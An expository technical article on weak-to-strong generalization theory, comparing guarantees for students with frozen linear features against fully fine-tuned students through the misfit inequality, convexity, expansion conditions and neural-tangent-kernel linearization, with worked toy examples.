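# Fixed linear features versus full fine-tuning in weak-to-strong theory

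## Frozen features, full fine-tuning and the question between them

Weak-to-strong generalization is the finding that a strong model trained on a weaker model's imperfect labels can become more accurate than the weaker model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) named the finding and introduced its standard experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using language models of the GPT-4 family at OpenAI. They were concerned about the limits of human supervision. Developers steer today's models largely by having humans rate outputs, which works as long as the humans can tell good output from bad. If a model writes a million lines of intricate code, some of the raters' judgements will be wrong, and they may not know which. The experiment replaces the human with a small model, so anyone with two models of different sizes can run it.

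The experiment has three training runs. First, a small model, the weak supervisor, trains on true labels for some task, such as judging whether an answer to a science question is correct. It then labels a fresh set of examples, and these predictions, errors included, are the weak labels. Next, a larger model, pre-trained on a large amount of general text, trains only on these weak labels. This model is the strong student. Finally, a second copy of the larger model trains on true labels to show how well the student could have done. Burns and colleagues call this copy's performance the strong ceiling.

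The student has no obvious reason to outperform its supervisor. Training rewards it for agreeing with the supervisor, even when the supervisor is wrong, and a student that agreed perfectly would be exactly as accurate as the supervisor. Burns and colleagues expect this outcome with unlimited data and no precautions. But pre-training may already have given the larger model a good internal encoding of the task. Training on the weak labels then only has to pick out something the model already encodes, and labels that are right most of the time may be enough for that.

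### Gain and performance gap recovered

The gain is the weak supervisor's error minus the strong student's error, both measured against the truth. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, define success as a strictly positive gain: the student's expected error must be lower than its supervisor's. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, brings in the ceiling as well:

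$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}$$

Suppose the supervisor answers 60% of test questions correctly, the student 72%, and the ceiling, a student trained on the true labels, 80%. The student's error is 28% against the supervisor's 40%, a gain of 12 percentage points. The gap between supervisor and ceiling is 20 points, so the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. PGR is 0 for a student that matches its supervisor, 1 for one that matches the ceiling, and negative for one that does worse than its supervisor.

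PGR can mislead when two students are trained in different ways, because each way of training has its own ceiling. If restricted training reaches at most 75% accuracy on true labels and unrestricted training reaches 80%, then two students that both reach 72% under the same 60% supervisor have the same 12-point gain, but the restricted student has a PGR of 80% and the unrestricted one 60%. Frozen and fine-tuned students differ in this way, so the gain is a safer measure for comparing them. It is also the quantity that the theorems bound.

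A good ceiling does not guarantee a gain, either. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, construct a case in which the student's squared error would be 1 if it trained on the truth, but is 4.25 when it trains on the labels of a supervisor whose own error is 3.25. The supervisor has one component of the truth exactly right, but the student's features cannot express that component. They can express all of the supervisor's errors, so the student copies the errors and loses the correct component.

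Researchers still use PGR to measure progress. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, scored a team of Claude agents by this measure, using a supervisor with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. On a dataset of human preferences between chat responses, two human researchers reached a PGR of 0.23 after tuning existing methods for seven days, while the agents reached 0.97 in five days. That result is specific to those two models and that dataset, though. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same study, a leading method the agents found brought no statistically significant improvement on a production model.

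### One network, two students

"Training the student" can mean two rather different things. Write the student as

$$f(x) = a \cdot h(x) = a_1 h_1(x) + \dots + a_k h_k(x).$$

Here $h$ is the representation, which comes from pre-training. It maps an input $x$ to a list $h(x)$ of $k$ features, the network's internal activations before its last layer. The last layer, called the linear head, only takes a weighted sum of these features, with weights given by the vector $a$.

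Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, write their networks in this form and define two ways to adapt one to a new task. Linear probing, used for the frozen student, freezes $h$ and trains only $a$. Full fine-tuning, used for the fine-tuned student, runs gradient descent on $a$ and all the weights in $h$ together, starting from the pre-trained values.

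A concept is linearly decodable from a representation if some choice of $a$ makes $a \cdot h(x)$ match the concept with small error. To measure this, one trains a linear head, called a linear probe, on the frozen activations with true labels and checks its accuracy on new examples. A concept can be decodable even if the network's own output doesn't use it, because the network's current head may weight the features differently.

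A toy case makes the difference between the students concrete. Let each input have three coordinates, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, each +1 or −1 independently and with equal chance. The network has three features:

$$h_1(x) = x_3, \qquad h_2(x) = |p_1 x_1 + p_2 x_2|, \qquad h_3(x) = |q_1 x_1 + q_2 x_2|.$$

Suppose pre-training has left the inner weights at $p = (1, 0)$ and $q = (0, 1)$. Then $h_2 = |x_1|$ and $h_3 = |x_2|$ both equal 1 for every input. The target concept is the product $x_1 x_2$, which is +1 when the first two signs agree and −1 when they differ. No head can extract it from these features, because the product is uncorrelated with $x_3$ and with any constant. The best a frozen student can do is output zero, for a mean squared error of 1. If the inner weights change to $p = (1, 1)$ and $q = (-1, 1)$, $h_2$ becomes 2 when the signs agree and 0 when they differ, and $h_3$ does the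 reverse. This change in the features makes the concept linearly decodable, since $\tfrac12 h_2 - \tfrac12 h_3$ equals $x_1 x_2$ exactly.

Whether fine-tuning is better depends on what is wrong with the labels. If the truth is $x_1 x_2$ and the supervisor's labels are $x_1 x_2 + \tfrac12 x_1$, the supervisor's mean squared error is ¼. The frozen student outputs zero and does far worse. The fine-tuned student recovers $x_1 x_2$ without the extra $x_1$ term. It cannot reproduce that term with any setting of its weights, because $h_2$ and $h_3$ do not change when both $x_1$ and $x_2$ flip sign. If the truth is instead $x_3$ and the labels are $x_3 + \tfrac12 x_1 x_2$, the supervisor's error is again ¼. The frozen student has the truth among its features and cannot express the mistake, but the fine-tuned student, trained until it fits the labels, adjusts its features to represent the mistake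 and copies it.

| Truth | Weak labels | Supervisor's error | Frozen student: error (gain) | Fine-tuned student: error (gain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 x_2$ | $x_1 x_2 + \tfrac12 x_1$ | ¼ | 1 (−¾) | 0 (+¼) |
| $x_3$ | $x_3 + \tfrac12 x_1 x_2$ | ¼ | 0 (+¼) | ¼ (0) |

If the head starts at $(0, \tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$, gradient descent with small steps on the squared error over all eight inputs reaches the fine-tuned results in the table. The main point of the example is the reversal between the two rows. Real networks have thousands of features instead of three, and nobody can tell beforehand which component of the labels is the concept and which is the mistake.

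In real language models, the information that is linearly decodable before training matters even when the student can change its features. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) took relations that a model already knew, such as which continent a place is in, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary animal name. If "crab" replaced Europe, for example, the correct answer for both Paris and Munich became "crab". They fine-tuned all the model's weights on some of the places without stating the rule, then tested it on the others. Within each of eleven models, the accuracy of a linear probe before fine-tuning correlated with success on the unseen cases at 0.87 to 0.92 across 70 relations. How well the model could recall the original facts was a poorer predictor. However, all the training labels followed the rule and there was no weak supervisor,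 so the result is evidence about which concepts a fine-tuned student can extend to new cases, but not about what it does with a supervisor's errors.

### What changes when the features move

Most of the theory studies students with frozen features. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) sort earlier work into abstract frameworks, which do not analyse gradient-based training, and models with linear or random features. Random features are set at random and not trained. They name only two earlier analyses that begin to go further. One is *From Linear to Nonlinear* by Oh, Song and Yun (2025), who describe the field in much the same terms. The focus on frozen features is partly due to a technical difficulty. Kumar and colleagues explain that analysing full fine-tuning requires following the path that gradient descent takes from the pre-trained weights, and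 no general formula for that path exists.

Kumar and colleagues call full fine-tuning the more common method in practice. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) likewise describes training a new head together with the pre-trained layers as closer to standard practice. Some theorists call training the head alone popular too, and other methods fall between the two. For example, one of the agent-found methods that Wen and colleagues report trains LoRA weights, which are small low-rank corrections to the network's existing weight matrices. These corrections are inside $h$, so the features change, though this is not full fine-tuning.

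Most of the theorems assume that the student's features are frozen, but in practice people usually fine-tune the whole model. A guarantee that holds only when $h$ is fixed would therefore cover few of the students that people train.

The first question is whether the existing proofs still apply when the features are trained. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under suitable conditions the gain is at least the misfit, the distance between the student's outputs and the weak labels. One condition is that the functions available to the student form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also available. Linear heads on fixed features satisfy this, since averaging two heads gives another head. Representing the average of two networks' outputs when their features differ generally takes a wider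 network than either, and Charikar and colleagues state that their theorems do not apply to non-convex sets. Li and Cai rely on a related property. Their student is linear in the labels, so training on the average of two supervisors' labels produces the average of the two students, and they note that nonlinear fine-tuning breaks this. The conclusions may still hold when these conditions fail, either for another reason or only while the features move very little.

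A separate question is whether training on weak labels can make a concept linearly decodable when it was not before. This happened in the toy network, but with a favorable starting point and an error that the network could not express. Burns and colleagues saw decodability rise in language models after fine-tuning on weak labels, so the effect seems worth explaining. Pre-training may still have to form much of the representation first, since Yao and colleagues find that students do better under weak supervision when pre-training has already produced linear representations of concepts. Showing that weak labels can make a concept decodable would also not establish a positive gain. The features could come to contain the concept while the student's head, trained only on weak labels, still reproduces the supervisor's mistakes.

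With this added freedom, a student that can build a feature for the concept can usually also build one for the supervisor's errors, and both lower the training loss. Burns and colleagues expect the risk of imitating errors to be greatest when they are systematic and easy to learn, as in the second row of the table. Random errors are harder to learn because the student has to memorize them one by one. The outcome then depends largely on whether the concept or the errors are easier to learn from the pre-trained weights, and on how long training lasts.

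## What is proved for a linear head, and which step needs fixed features

The theorem that the gain is at least the misfit has a short proof, and fixed features enter it at a single step. Write $g(x)$ for the truth, $w(x)$ for the weak label and $s(x)$ for the output of the trained student. Distances between these functions are mean squared differences over the distribution of inputs:

$$\|u-v\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[(u(x)-v(x))^2\big], \qquad \langle u,v\rangle = \mathbb{E}\big[u(x)\,v(x)\big].$$

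The supervisor's error is then $\|w-g\|^2$, the student's error is $\|s-g\|^2$, and the misfit is $\|s-w\|^2$.

### The misfit inequality

Charikar and colleagues begin by expanding the supervisor's error around the student's output:

$$\|w-g\|^2 = \|s-g\|^2 + \|s-w\|^2 + 2\langle g-s,\; s-w\rangle.$$

Moving the student's error to the left-hand side gives

$$\text{gain} = \text{misfit} + 2\langle g-s,\; s-w\rangle.$$

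So far this is only algebra, so it holds for every student, frozen or fine-tuned, well or badly trained. The theorem's assumptions are used only to show that the last term, the cross term, is not negative.

Let $V$ be the set of all functions that the student can compute. With frozen features $h$ and a linear head, $V$ contains the functions $a \cdot h(x)$ for every choice of $a$. This set is convex:

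$$\lambda\,(a\cdot h) + (1-\lambda)\,(b\cdot h) = (\lambda a + (1-\lambda) b)\cdot h.$$

The same holds for students with random features.

Training on the weak labels with squared loss finds the function in $V$ closest to $w$. Geometrically, $s$ is the projection of $w$ onto $V$. Now suppose that the truth $g$ is also in $V$, and take a small step from the student towards the truth:

$$s_t = s + t\,(g-s), \qquad 0<t<1.$$

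Both ends of this line segment are in $V$, so by convexity every $s_t$ is in $V$ too. No function in $V$ is closer to $w$ than $s$, so $\|s_t-w\|^2 \ge \|s-w\|^2$. Expanding the left side leaves

$$2t\,\langle g-s,\;s-w\rangle + t^2\,\|g-s\|^2 \ge 0.$$

Dividing by $t$ and letting $t$ go to zero shows that the inner product is at least zero. The cross term is therefore nonnegative, so the gain is at least the misfit. This is the generalized Pythagorean inequality. In the triangle formed by $w$, $s$ and $g$, the angle at $s$ is at least 90 degrees, so the squared length of the opposite side is at least the sum of the squared lengths of the other two.

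The result is slightly stronger for a linear head with no limit on its weights. $V$ is then a whole linear subspace, so $t$ can also be negative. This forces the inner product to be exactly zero, so the gain equals the misfit. The misfit here is the part of the weak labels that the features cannot represent. Since the features can represent the truth, that part is entirely error, and removing it reduces the total error.

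The theorem uses five assumptions:

- The features $h$ stay fixed while the student trains on the weak labels.
- The heads that the student may use form a convex set. Linear heads do, and so do linear heads with a cap on the size of their weights.
- Some head on these features computes the truth exactly, so that $g$ is in $V$.
- The loss is squared error, so training minimizes the same distance that measures the student's error against the truth.
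- The student reaches the exact minimum over the whole distribution of inputs, which in effect means unlimited weakly labelled data and perfect optimization.

The supervisor can be any function, but the guarantee can be empty. If the student's features can express the weak labels exactly, then $w$ is in $V$, the student converges to $w$, and both the misfit and the gain are zero.

The proof needs fixed features only for the segment from $s$ to $g$. It is enough for the student to be able to move a short way straight towards the truth without leaving the set of functions it can compute, so $V$ need not be convex as a whole. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) supports this reading with a more general inequality that has an extra inner-product term. Convexity fixes the sign of that term, which recovers the theorem of Charikar and colleagues.

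### When the assumptions hold only roughly

No real model has features that express the truth perfectly, and no real dataset is infinite. For this case Charikar and colleagues prove a second theorem. Let $\varepsilon$ be the squared error of the best available head, the one a student would find with unlimited true labels. Let $n$ be the number of weakly labelled examples and $C$ a measure of how complex the set of heads is. If all outputs are bounded, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

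$$\text{gain} \;\ge\; \text{misfit} - O(\sqrt{\varepsilon}) - O\!\left(\Big(\tfrac{C}{n}\Big)^{1/4}\right) - O\!\left(\Big(\tfrac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}\Big)^{1/4}\right).$$

The first correction can be large even when $\varepsilon$ is small, because it contains $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The square root appears because the triangle inequality holds for distances but not for squared distances. Squaring the inequality produces cross terms such as $2\sqrt{\varepsilon\,\|w-g\|^2}$. Suppose the supervisor's error is 0.25 and the best head's error is $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The derivation then subtracts at least $2(0.01) + 2\sqrt{0.01 \times 0.25} = 0.12$ from the misfit, which is almost half of the supervisor's error.

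Some correction of this kind is unavoidable. For an unrestricted linear head one can work out the gain exactly. Write $w_\perp$ and $g_\perp$ for the parts of the weak labels and of the truth that lie outside the span of the student's features. Then

$$\text{gain} = \text{misfit} - 2\langle w_\perp,\, g_\perp\rangle.$$

The subtracted term is large when the supervisor is right about something the student cannot express. In Li and Cai's counterexample, the component the student loses has squared size 1, so the misfit is 1, the subtracted term is 2, and the gain is −1.

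The data terms shrink at a rate of $n^{-1/4}$, so halving them takes sixteen times as many weak labels. $C$ refers only to the heads. If the features could change, a bound of this type would need a complexity measure for the entire network, which would normally be far larger.

Charikar and colleagues tested the relation on molecules. They froze a 12-layer transformer pre-trained on chemical structures and trained a linear head on it to predict properties such as solubility, using labels from much smaller transformers. The gain followed the misfit closely. They also tried using the theorem to choose among eight supervisors, picking the one whose error minus the misfit was smallest. On a lipophilicity dataset, this selected the supervisor with the best student. On a hydration dataset (FreeSolv), the selected student had an error of about 5.0, while the best student had an error of 3.8. In several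 cases the supposed upper bound on the student's error was negative, as low as −0.89. Since an error can't be negative, the correction terms can't have been negligible in those cases, as they point out.

### What goes wrong when the student can choose its features

With trainable features, the set of functions is generally no longer convex, as networks with one hidden layer of $k$ ReLU units show. Each unit outputs $\max(0,\, p\cdot x + b)$, so on two-dimensional inputs its output bends along the line $p\cdot x + b = 0$ and is linear on either side. A network with $k$ units therefore bends along at most $k$ lines. If two such networks each bend along $k$ lines and have none in common, their average bends along $2k$ lines, so no network with $k$ units can represent it. If the features are frozen, all heads share the same lines, so averaging two heads adds no new ones.

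Whether the lack of convexity does harm depends on the labels. Let $c(x)$ be the concept and $e(x)$ a pattern in the supervisor's errors, and suppose these two features are uncorrelated and each has a mean square of 1. We can represent any function $\alpha c + \beta e$ as the point $(\alpha, \beta)$, and the mean squared difference between two functions is the squared distance between their points. The truth is $(1, 0)$. The supervisor's labels give the concept too little weight and include some of the error pattern, which puts them at $(0.45, 0.55)$. Their squared error is $0.55^2 + 0.55^2 = 0.605$.

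A student whose only feature is $c$ can reach only the points on the horizontal axis. The point nearest the weak labels is $(0.45, 0)$, with an error of 0.3025. The gain is also 0.3025, and so is the misfit, as the theorem requires. A student with a head on both features can reach the whole plane, so it copies the weak labels and gains nothing.

A student that can learn either feature but not both can reach only the points on the two axes. This set is not convex, since the midpoint between $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ is on neither axis. The lowest misfit on the concept axis is 0.3025, at $(0.45, 0)$, and the lowest on the error axis is 0.2025, at $(0, 0.55)$. A student that minimizes its training loss therefore learns the error pattern and drops the concept. Its error against the truth is $1 + 0.55^2 = 1.3025$, more than twice the supervisor's.

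| Features the student can use | Weak labels | Student's output | Misfit | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept only | (0.45, 0.55) | (0.45, 0) | 0.3025 | 0.3025 | +0.3025 |
| Both together | (0.45, 0.55) | (0.45, 0.55) | 0 | 0.605 | 0 |
| Either one, but only one | (0.45, 0.55) | (0, 0.55) | 0.2025 | 1.3025 | −0.6975 |
| Either one, but only one | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.6, 0) | 0.16 | 0.16 | +0.16 |

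The proof fails at the step towards the truth. Starting from $(0, 0.55)$, a small move in the direction of $(1, 0)$ would bring the student closer to both the truth and the weak labels, but it leads off the axis, where the student cannot represent any function. The cross term is −0.9, which is larger in magnitude than the misfit of 0.2025.

The last row of the table has the same student with slightly better labels. At $(0.6, 0.4)$ the supervisor's error is 0.32. The concept is now the larger component, so the student selects it and gains 0.16, even though the set of functions is still non-convex. Losing convexity therefore removes the guarantee of a gain, but a gain is still possible. In this example, it depends on which component is larger in the weak labels.

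The starting point also matters. With the labels $(0.45, 0.55)$, a student that starts on the concept axis and trains by small steps settles at $(0.45, 0)$, because to reach the error axis it would have to pass through $(0, 0)$, where the training loss rises to 0.505. The squared loss has no such separate local minima over a convex set, so the theorem needs no assumption about where training starts. A theorem about a fine-tuned student would need one.

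A large language model is perhaps closer to the student with both features, since it can represent a great many features. If it is flexible enough to fit any labels on its training examples, then its possible outputs on those examples include every output, and the set of all outputs is convex. The inequality then holds on those examples, but the misfit is zero, so it guarantees no gain.

There is some evidence that mild non-convexity is harmless. Charikar and colleagues repeated a synthetic experiment with a tanh, ReLU or sigmoid function applied after the linear head. The gain still matched the misfit well, although none of these functions gives a convex set. But the features remained frozen, so these students could not replace a feature for the concept with one that fits the errors, as the third student in the table does.

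### Averaging several students

Convexity already causes trouble with frozen features once the task is classification. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the inequality to Bregman divergences, a family of loss functions built from a strictly convex function $\psi$:

$$D_\psi(u,v) = \psi(u) - \psi(v) - \langle u-v,\;\nabla\psi(v)\rangle.$$

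This family includes squared error and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another. KL divergence differs from the usual cross-entropy loss only by a term that does not depend on the model being trained. The Pythagorean inequality holds for the whole family, so if the student's class is convex and contains the truth, the student's cross-entropy against the truth is lower than the supervisor's by at least the KL misfit.

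The theorem also requires the student to minimize $\mathrm{KL}(s\,\|\,w)$, with its own output in the first position. KL divergence is not symmetric, and ordinary cross-entropy training minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(w\,\|\,s)$, so the result does not cover it even when the class is convex.

A logistic head, which passes $a\cdot h$ through a sigmoid to get a probability, doesn't give a convex class either, because the average of two sigmoid curves is generally not a sigmoid curve. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore let the student be a weighted average of $k$ members of the class, trained jointly. The gain is then at least the misfit minus an error term of order $1/\sqrt{k}$, or $\sqrt{c/k}$ with $c$ label classes. The true function must still be in the original class, and the students' probabilities must stay away from zero, which regularization can enforce.

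The idea behind the proof is sampling. Any function in the convex hull of the class, the smallest convex set that contains it, is a weighted average of possibly very many students. Draw $k$ of these at random according to their weights and average them. Some such draw does almost as well as the full average on the training loss, with a shortfall that shrinks like $1/k$. Turning this into a statement about cross-entropy against the truth costs a square root. The appendix gives the total explicitly:

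$$\frac{1}{8k}\sum_{i=1}^{c}\rho_i \;+\; \Big(\max_i \rho_i\Big)^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{c}{4k}}, \qquad \rho_i = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_f \frac{1}{f_i(X)}\Big],$$

where $f_i(X)$ is the probability that student $f$ gives to class $i$ on input $X$.

A single fine-tuned network is the case $k=1$. With two labels, the total is smallest when every student in the class always answers 50/50, which makes each $\rho_i$ equal to 2. The error term at $k=1$ is therefore at least 2.5 nats, the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms. Always answering 50/50 gives a loss of only 0.69 nats, so the theorem gives no usable guarantee for one network. Averaging 100 students lowers the minimum to about 0.2, but if students may give either label a probability as low as 0.1 on any input, the term at $k=100$ is still about 2.3. The true shortfall is probably much smaller, and Mulgund and Pabbaraju remark that their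 experiments look considerably tighter than the theorem.

They also note that the theorem applies to much larger classes than linear probes. If the class were every network that fine-tuning can produce, the guarantee would concern an ensemble, such as a hundred fine-tuned copies of the model trained together, with their probabilities averaged. Even ignoring the extra compute, this probably would not help much with imitation. In the two-feature example, averages of points on the two axes fill the whole plane. For example, the mean of $(0.9, 0)$ and $(0, 1.1)$ is exactly the weak label $(0.45, 0.55)$. Making the class convex therefore rules out harm by letting the averaged student copy the supervisor, including its mistakes. This avoids the single student's loss of 0.6975, but with the labels $(0.6, 0.4)$ it would also remove the single student's gain of 0.16.

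Mulgund and Pabbaraju froze the features in their experiments and trained averages of 100 logistic heads on larger GPT-2 models, using labels from the smallest GPT-2, on four text datasets. The student's test loss was always below the supervisor's, and larger students had both a larger misfit and a lower loss. The gain was smaller than the misfit, which Mulgund and Pabbaraju attribute largely to the failure of the assumption that the class contains the truth, since heads trained on true labels also had a substantial loss. When they measured errors against the best available head instead of the truth, the gain and the misfit agreed much better. Their accuracies were lower than those of Burns and colleagues, and one reason they give is that the earlier work fine-tuned the whole model.

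### Conditions that do not mention features

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) analyse classification without using projections in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Their conditions concern which examples resemble each other and how consistently the student treats them. In their running example, the supervisor is a crude rule that labels a film review positive if it contains "incredible" more often than "horrible", negative in the opposite case, and otherwise gives no label. The rule mislabels a negative review that contains "incredible" but correctly labels a paraphrase that uses "horrible" instead. A student that gives both versions the same answer can therefore reproduce the mistake only by getting the paraphrase wrong too.

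To turn this into a theorem, Lang and colleagues give each example a neighbourhood, such as its fluent paraphrases. They call a student robust at an example if it gives the same answer throughout the neighbourhood. Expansion is a condition on the data that concerns the correctly labelled examples on which the student is both right and robust. If these make up more than some minimum share of all correctly labelled examples, their neighbours must make up at least $c$ times that share of the mislabelled ones. With a large $c$, most mislabelled examples have correctly labelled neighbours whose labels contradict theirs.

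Let $\alpha$, below one half, be the supervisor's error rate on the examples of one true class that it labels. For a student that disagrees with the weak labels, or fails to be robust, on at most a fraction $(1-\alpha+3c\alpha)/4$ of these examples,

$$\text{student's error} \;\le\; \text{disagreement with weak labels} + \alpha\Big(1-\tfrac{3}{2}c\Big) + \frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\,P(\text{not robust}).$$

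The student beats the supervisor whenever the right-hand side is below $\alpha$. Disagreement with the supervisor raises this bound on the student's error, whereas it lowers the bound in the misfit inequality. The misfit inequality assumes that the features can express the truth and that the student is the best fit, so any part of the supervisor's labels the student fails to fit must be the supervisor's error. Lang and colleagues do not assume that the student can express the truth, so a disagreement could equally be the student's mistake.

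The student in this bound may be any classifier from any class, which in principle includes every fully fine-tuned network. The bound does not require frozen features, convexity or a particular training method. An early version of the argument required the student to give the same answer on every neighbour of an example. This is demanding, and earlier work on self-training also assumed it. Lang and colleagues require the same answer only on most neighbours of most examples, but assume a correspondingly stronger form of expansion. A fine-tuned language model could plausibly meet this relaxed requirement.

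Their measurements used a linear classifier on frozen embeddings from SentenceBERT, a pre-trained sentence encoder. For negative reviews, the rule was wrong 11% of the time and they estimated $c$ at 0.848. A sharper version of the bound limited the student's error to 5%, and the error was 4% in the worst of five training runs. For positive reviews, the rule was wrong 33% of the time and $c$ was lower, at 0.497. The bound was 37%, so it did not guarantee an improvement, and the student's worst error was 35%. In this small test, the bound guaranteed a gain only in the case where there was one.

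A student with frozen features can still copy the weak rule. Lang and colleagues point out that a linear classifier on word counts can fit every weak label by putting all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible", and so learn nothing beyond the rule. The SentenceBERT student's features are also fixed, but they make it hard to treat two paraphrases differently because of one word.

A fully fine-tuned student would require at least three checks. The most direct is to test its robustness after training on the weak labels, by generating paraphrases and counting how often its answer changes. A fine-tuned model could learn to react to the trigger words just as the word-count model does, and would then fail this test. The numbers from the negative reviews show how visible the failure might be. If $\alpha$ were 0.11 and $c$ stayed at 0.848, the theorem implies that a student copying every weak label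 would be non-robust on more than 29% of the examples.

Expansion must also be measured again when the features become trainable. Its value $c$ is a minimum over all sets of examples that some student in the class could get right. Training the features enlarges the class and adds more such sets, so $c$ can only fall or stay the same. Finding the exact minimum is intractable, so Lang and colleagues approximate it by retraining the student on many different samples and keeping the lowest value. This takes little compute for a linear head but much more for a language model.

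The third requirement is enough data for the measured $c$ to carry over to new examples. The error in the estimate is of order $\sqrt{\mathrm{VC}/n}$, up to logarithmic factors, where VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of the family of sets that has to expand, meaning the largest number of examples the family can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers this dimension is about the number of features. For whole networks it generally grows with the number of weights, so with billions of weights the formal guarantee would be useless at any realistic $n$, although the heuristic measurement might still be informative. Neighbourhoods also need a definition that stays fixed while the student's features change during training, such as one based on paraphrases rather than on closeness in the student's own representation.

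### Two analyses of noise and limited data

Other theorems prove gains that the misfit inequality does not capture, because they account for limited or noisy data. Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, study a linear student that fits every weak label with the smallest possible weights. Its features are Gaussian with a spiked covariance, meaning that a few directions vary much more than the rest. In some regimes, the student's error on new examples goes to zero given enough weak labels, even though the supervisor's accuracy approaches that of random guessing and the student can represent the supervisor completely. The features are fixed throughout. They represent intermediate activations when only a head is trained, and tangent features (the gradients of the output with respect to the weights) when fine-tuning changes the weights very little.

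*Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the supervisor and student fixed features that each span a low-dimensional space, whose dimension is called the intrinsic dimension. In its analysis, the supervisor's errors come mainly from noise in its own training labels. The student inherits that noise where the two spaces overlap, but reduces it by a factor of $d_s/N$ where they differ, where $d_s$ is the student's intrinsic dimension and $N$ is the number of weak labels. The analysis is for linear probing. The paper extends it to full fine-tuning by replacing the frozen features with tangent features, on the grounds that fine-tuning approximately stays in the kernel regime, where the network acts as a linear model in its weight changes.

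## When full fine-tuning behaves like a linear model

Full fine-tuning changes every weight of the student, but it may change each one only slightly. The output then depends almost linearly on the changes, so the fine-tuned student again behaves like a linear model on fixed features. There are many more of these features than there are in the student's last layer, but much of what holds for a linear head also holds for them.

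### The first-order expansion

Let $\theta$ be the vector of all the network's weights, $\theta_0$ their pre-trained values and $f(x;\theta)$ the output on input $x$. The first-order Taylor expansion around the pre-trained weights is

$$f(x;\theta) \;\approx\; f(x;\theta_0) + \varphi(x)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0), \qquad \varphi(x) = \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0).$$

The vector $\varphi(x)$ contains the tangent features of $x$. It has one entry per weight, equal to the rate at which the output on $x$ changes with that weight. Since $\varphi$ depends only on the pre-trained weights, the right-hand side is a linear model whose coefficients are the weight changes.

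The gradient features include the last-layer features. If the output is $a\cdot h(x)$ and $u$ stands for the weights inside $h$, the gradient with respect to $a$ is $h(x)$, and the gradient with respect to $u$ is $\sum_j a_j \nabla_u h_j(x)$. A linearized student can therefore express everything that a linear head can, and usually far more. However, if the student starts with a new head set to zero, all the $a_j$ are zero, so the additional features vanish and the student is just a linear head to first order.

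The inner product of two inputs' tangent features is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK:

$$K(x,x') = \varphi(x)\cdot\varphi(x').$$

The kernel $K(x,x')$ measures how much training on one input changes the output on another. Suppose gradient descent takes a step of size $\eta$ on a single example $x'$, where the loss has derivative $\chi$ with respect to the output. The weights change by $-\eta\chi\,\varphi(x')$, so the output on $x$ changes by $-\eta\chi\,K(x,x')$. If $K(x,x')$ is zero, the label of $x'$ has no effect on the output on $x$.

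*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) sets two conditions for kernel behaviour. Each step must change the output by about as much as the gradient predicts, and the gradient must be about the same after training as before. The paper calls the second condition "fixed features", but this refers only to the tangent features. The last-layer activations can still change, and a small change in them can matter a great deal.

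### A concept that only the gradient contains

Take two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, each +1 or −1 independently and with equal chance, and a network with a single unit,

$$f(x;w) = \tfrac12 (w\cdot x)^2,$$

whose pre-trained weights are $w=(1,0)$. Its output is $\tfrac12 x_1^2 = \tfrac12$ for every input. The last-layer feature is constant, so no linear head can read the concept $x_1x_2$ from it. The gradient, however, is

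$$\nabla_w f = (w\cdot x)\,x = x_1\,(x_1, x_2) = (1,\; x_1x_2),$$

and its second entry is the concept itself. For a small weight change $v$, the network computes approximately $\tfrac12 + v_1 + v_2\,x_1x_2$.

A small step to $w=(1,\varepsilon)$ turns the unit's activation into

$$\tfrac12(x_1+\varepsilon x_2)^2 = \tfrac{1+\varepsilon^2}{2} + \varepsilon\,x_1x_2.$$

The expansion omits only the constant $\varepsilon^2/2$. A linear head with a constant term can now recover the concept exactly by subtracting the constant part and dividing by $\varepsilon$. So fine-tuning can make a concept linearly decodable without leaving the kernel regime, and the rise in decodability that Burns and colleagues saw does not prove that their models left it. The new signal is weak, though. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the head must multiply the activation by 100, which also multiplies any noise by 100.

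Now let the truth be $x_1x_2$ and the weak labels $0.8\,x_1x_2 + 0.5\,x_1$. The supervisor's error is $0.2^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.29$. The linearized student can express constants and multiples of $x_1x_2$. Its best fit to the weak labels is $0.8\,x_1x_2$, because the $x_1$ term is uncorrelated with both tangent features. The student's error is 0.04, a gain of 0.25 over the supervisor. The misfit, which is the mean square of the missing $0.5\,x_1$, is also 0.25. The student keeps the incorrect coefficient of 0.8 because its features can express that part of the supervisor's mistake.

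This calculation applies to the linear model, which needs the weight change $(-0.5,\,0.8)$ to reach $0.8\,x_1x_2$. That change is large enough that the real unit behaves differently from the linear model. Gradient descent with small steps takes the real unit to $w_1 = w_2 \approx 0.63$, where it outputs $0.4 + 0.4\,x_1x_2$ and has an error of 0.52, which is worse than the supervisor's.

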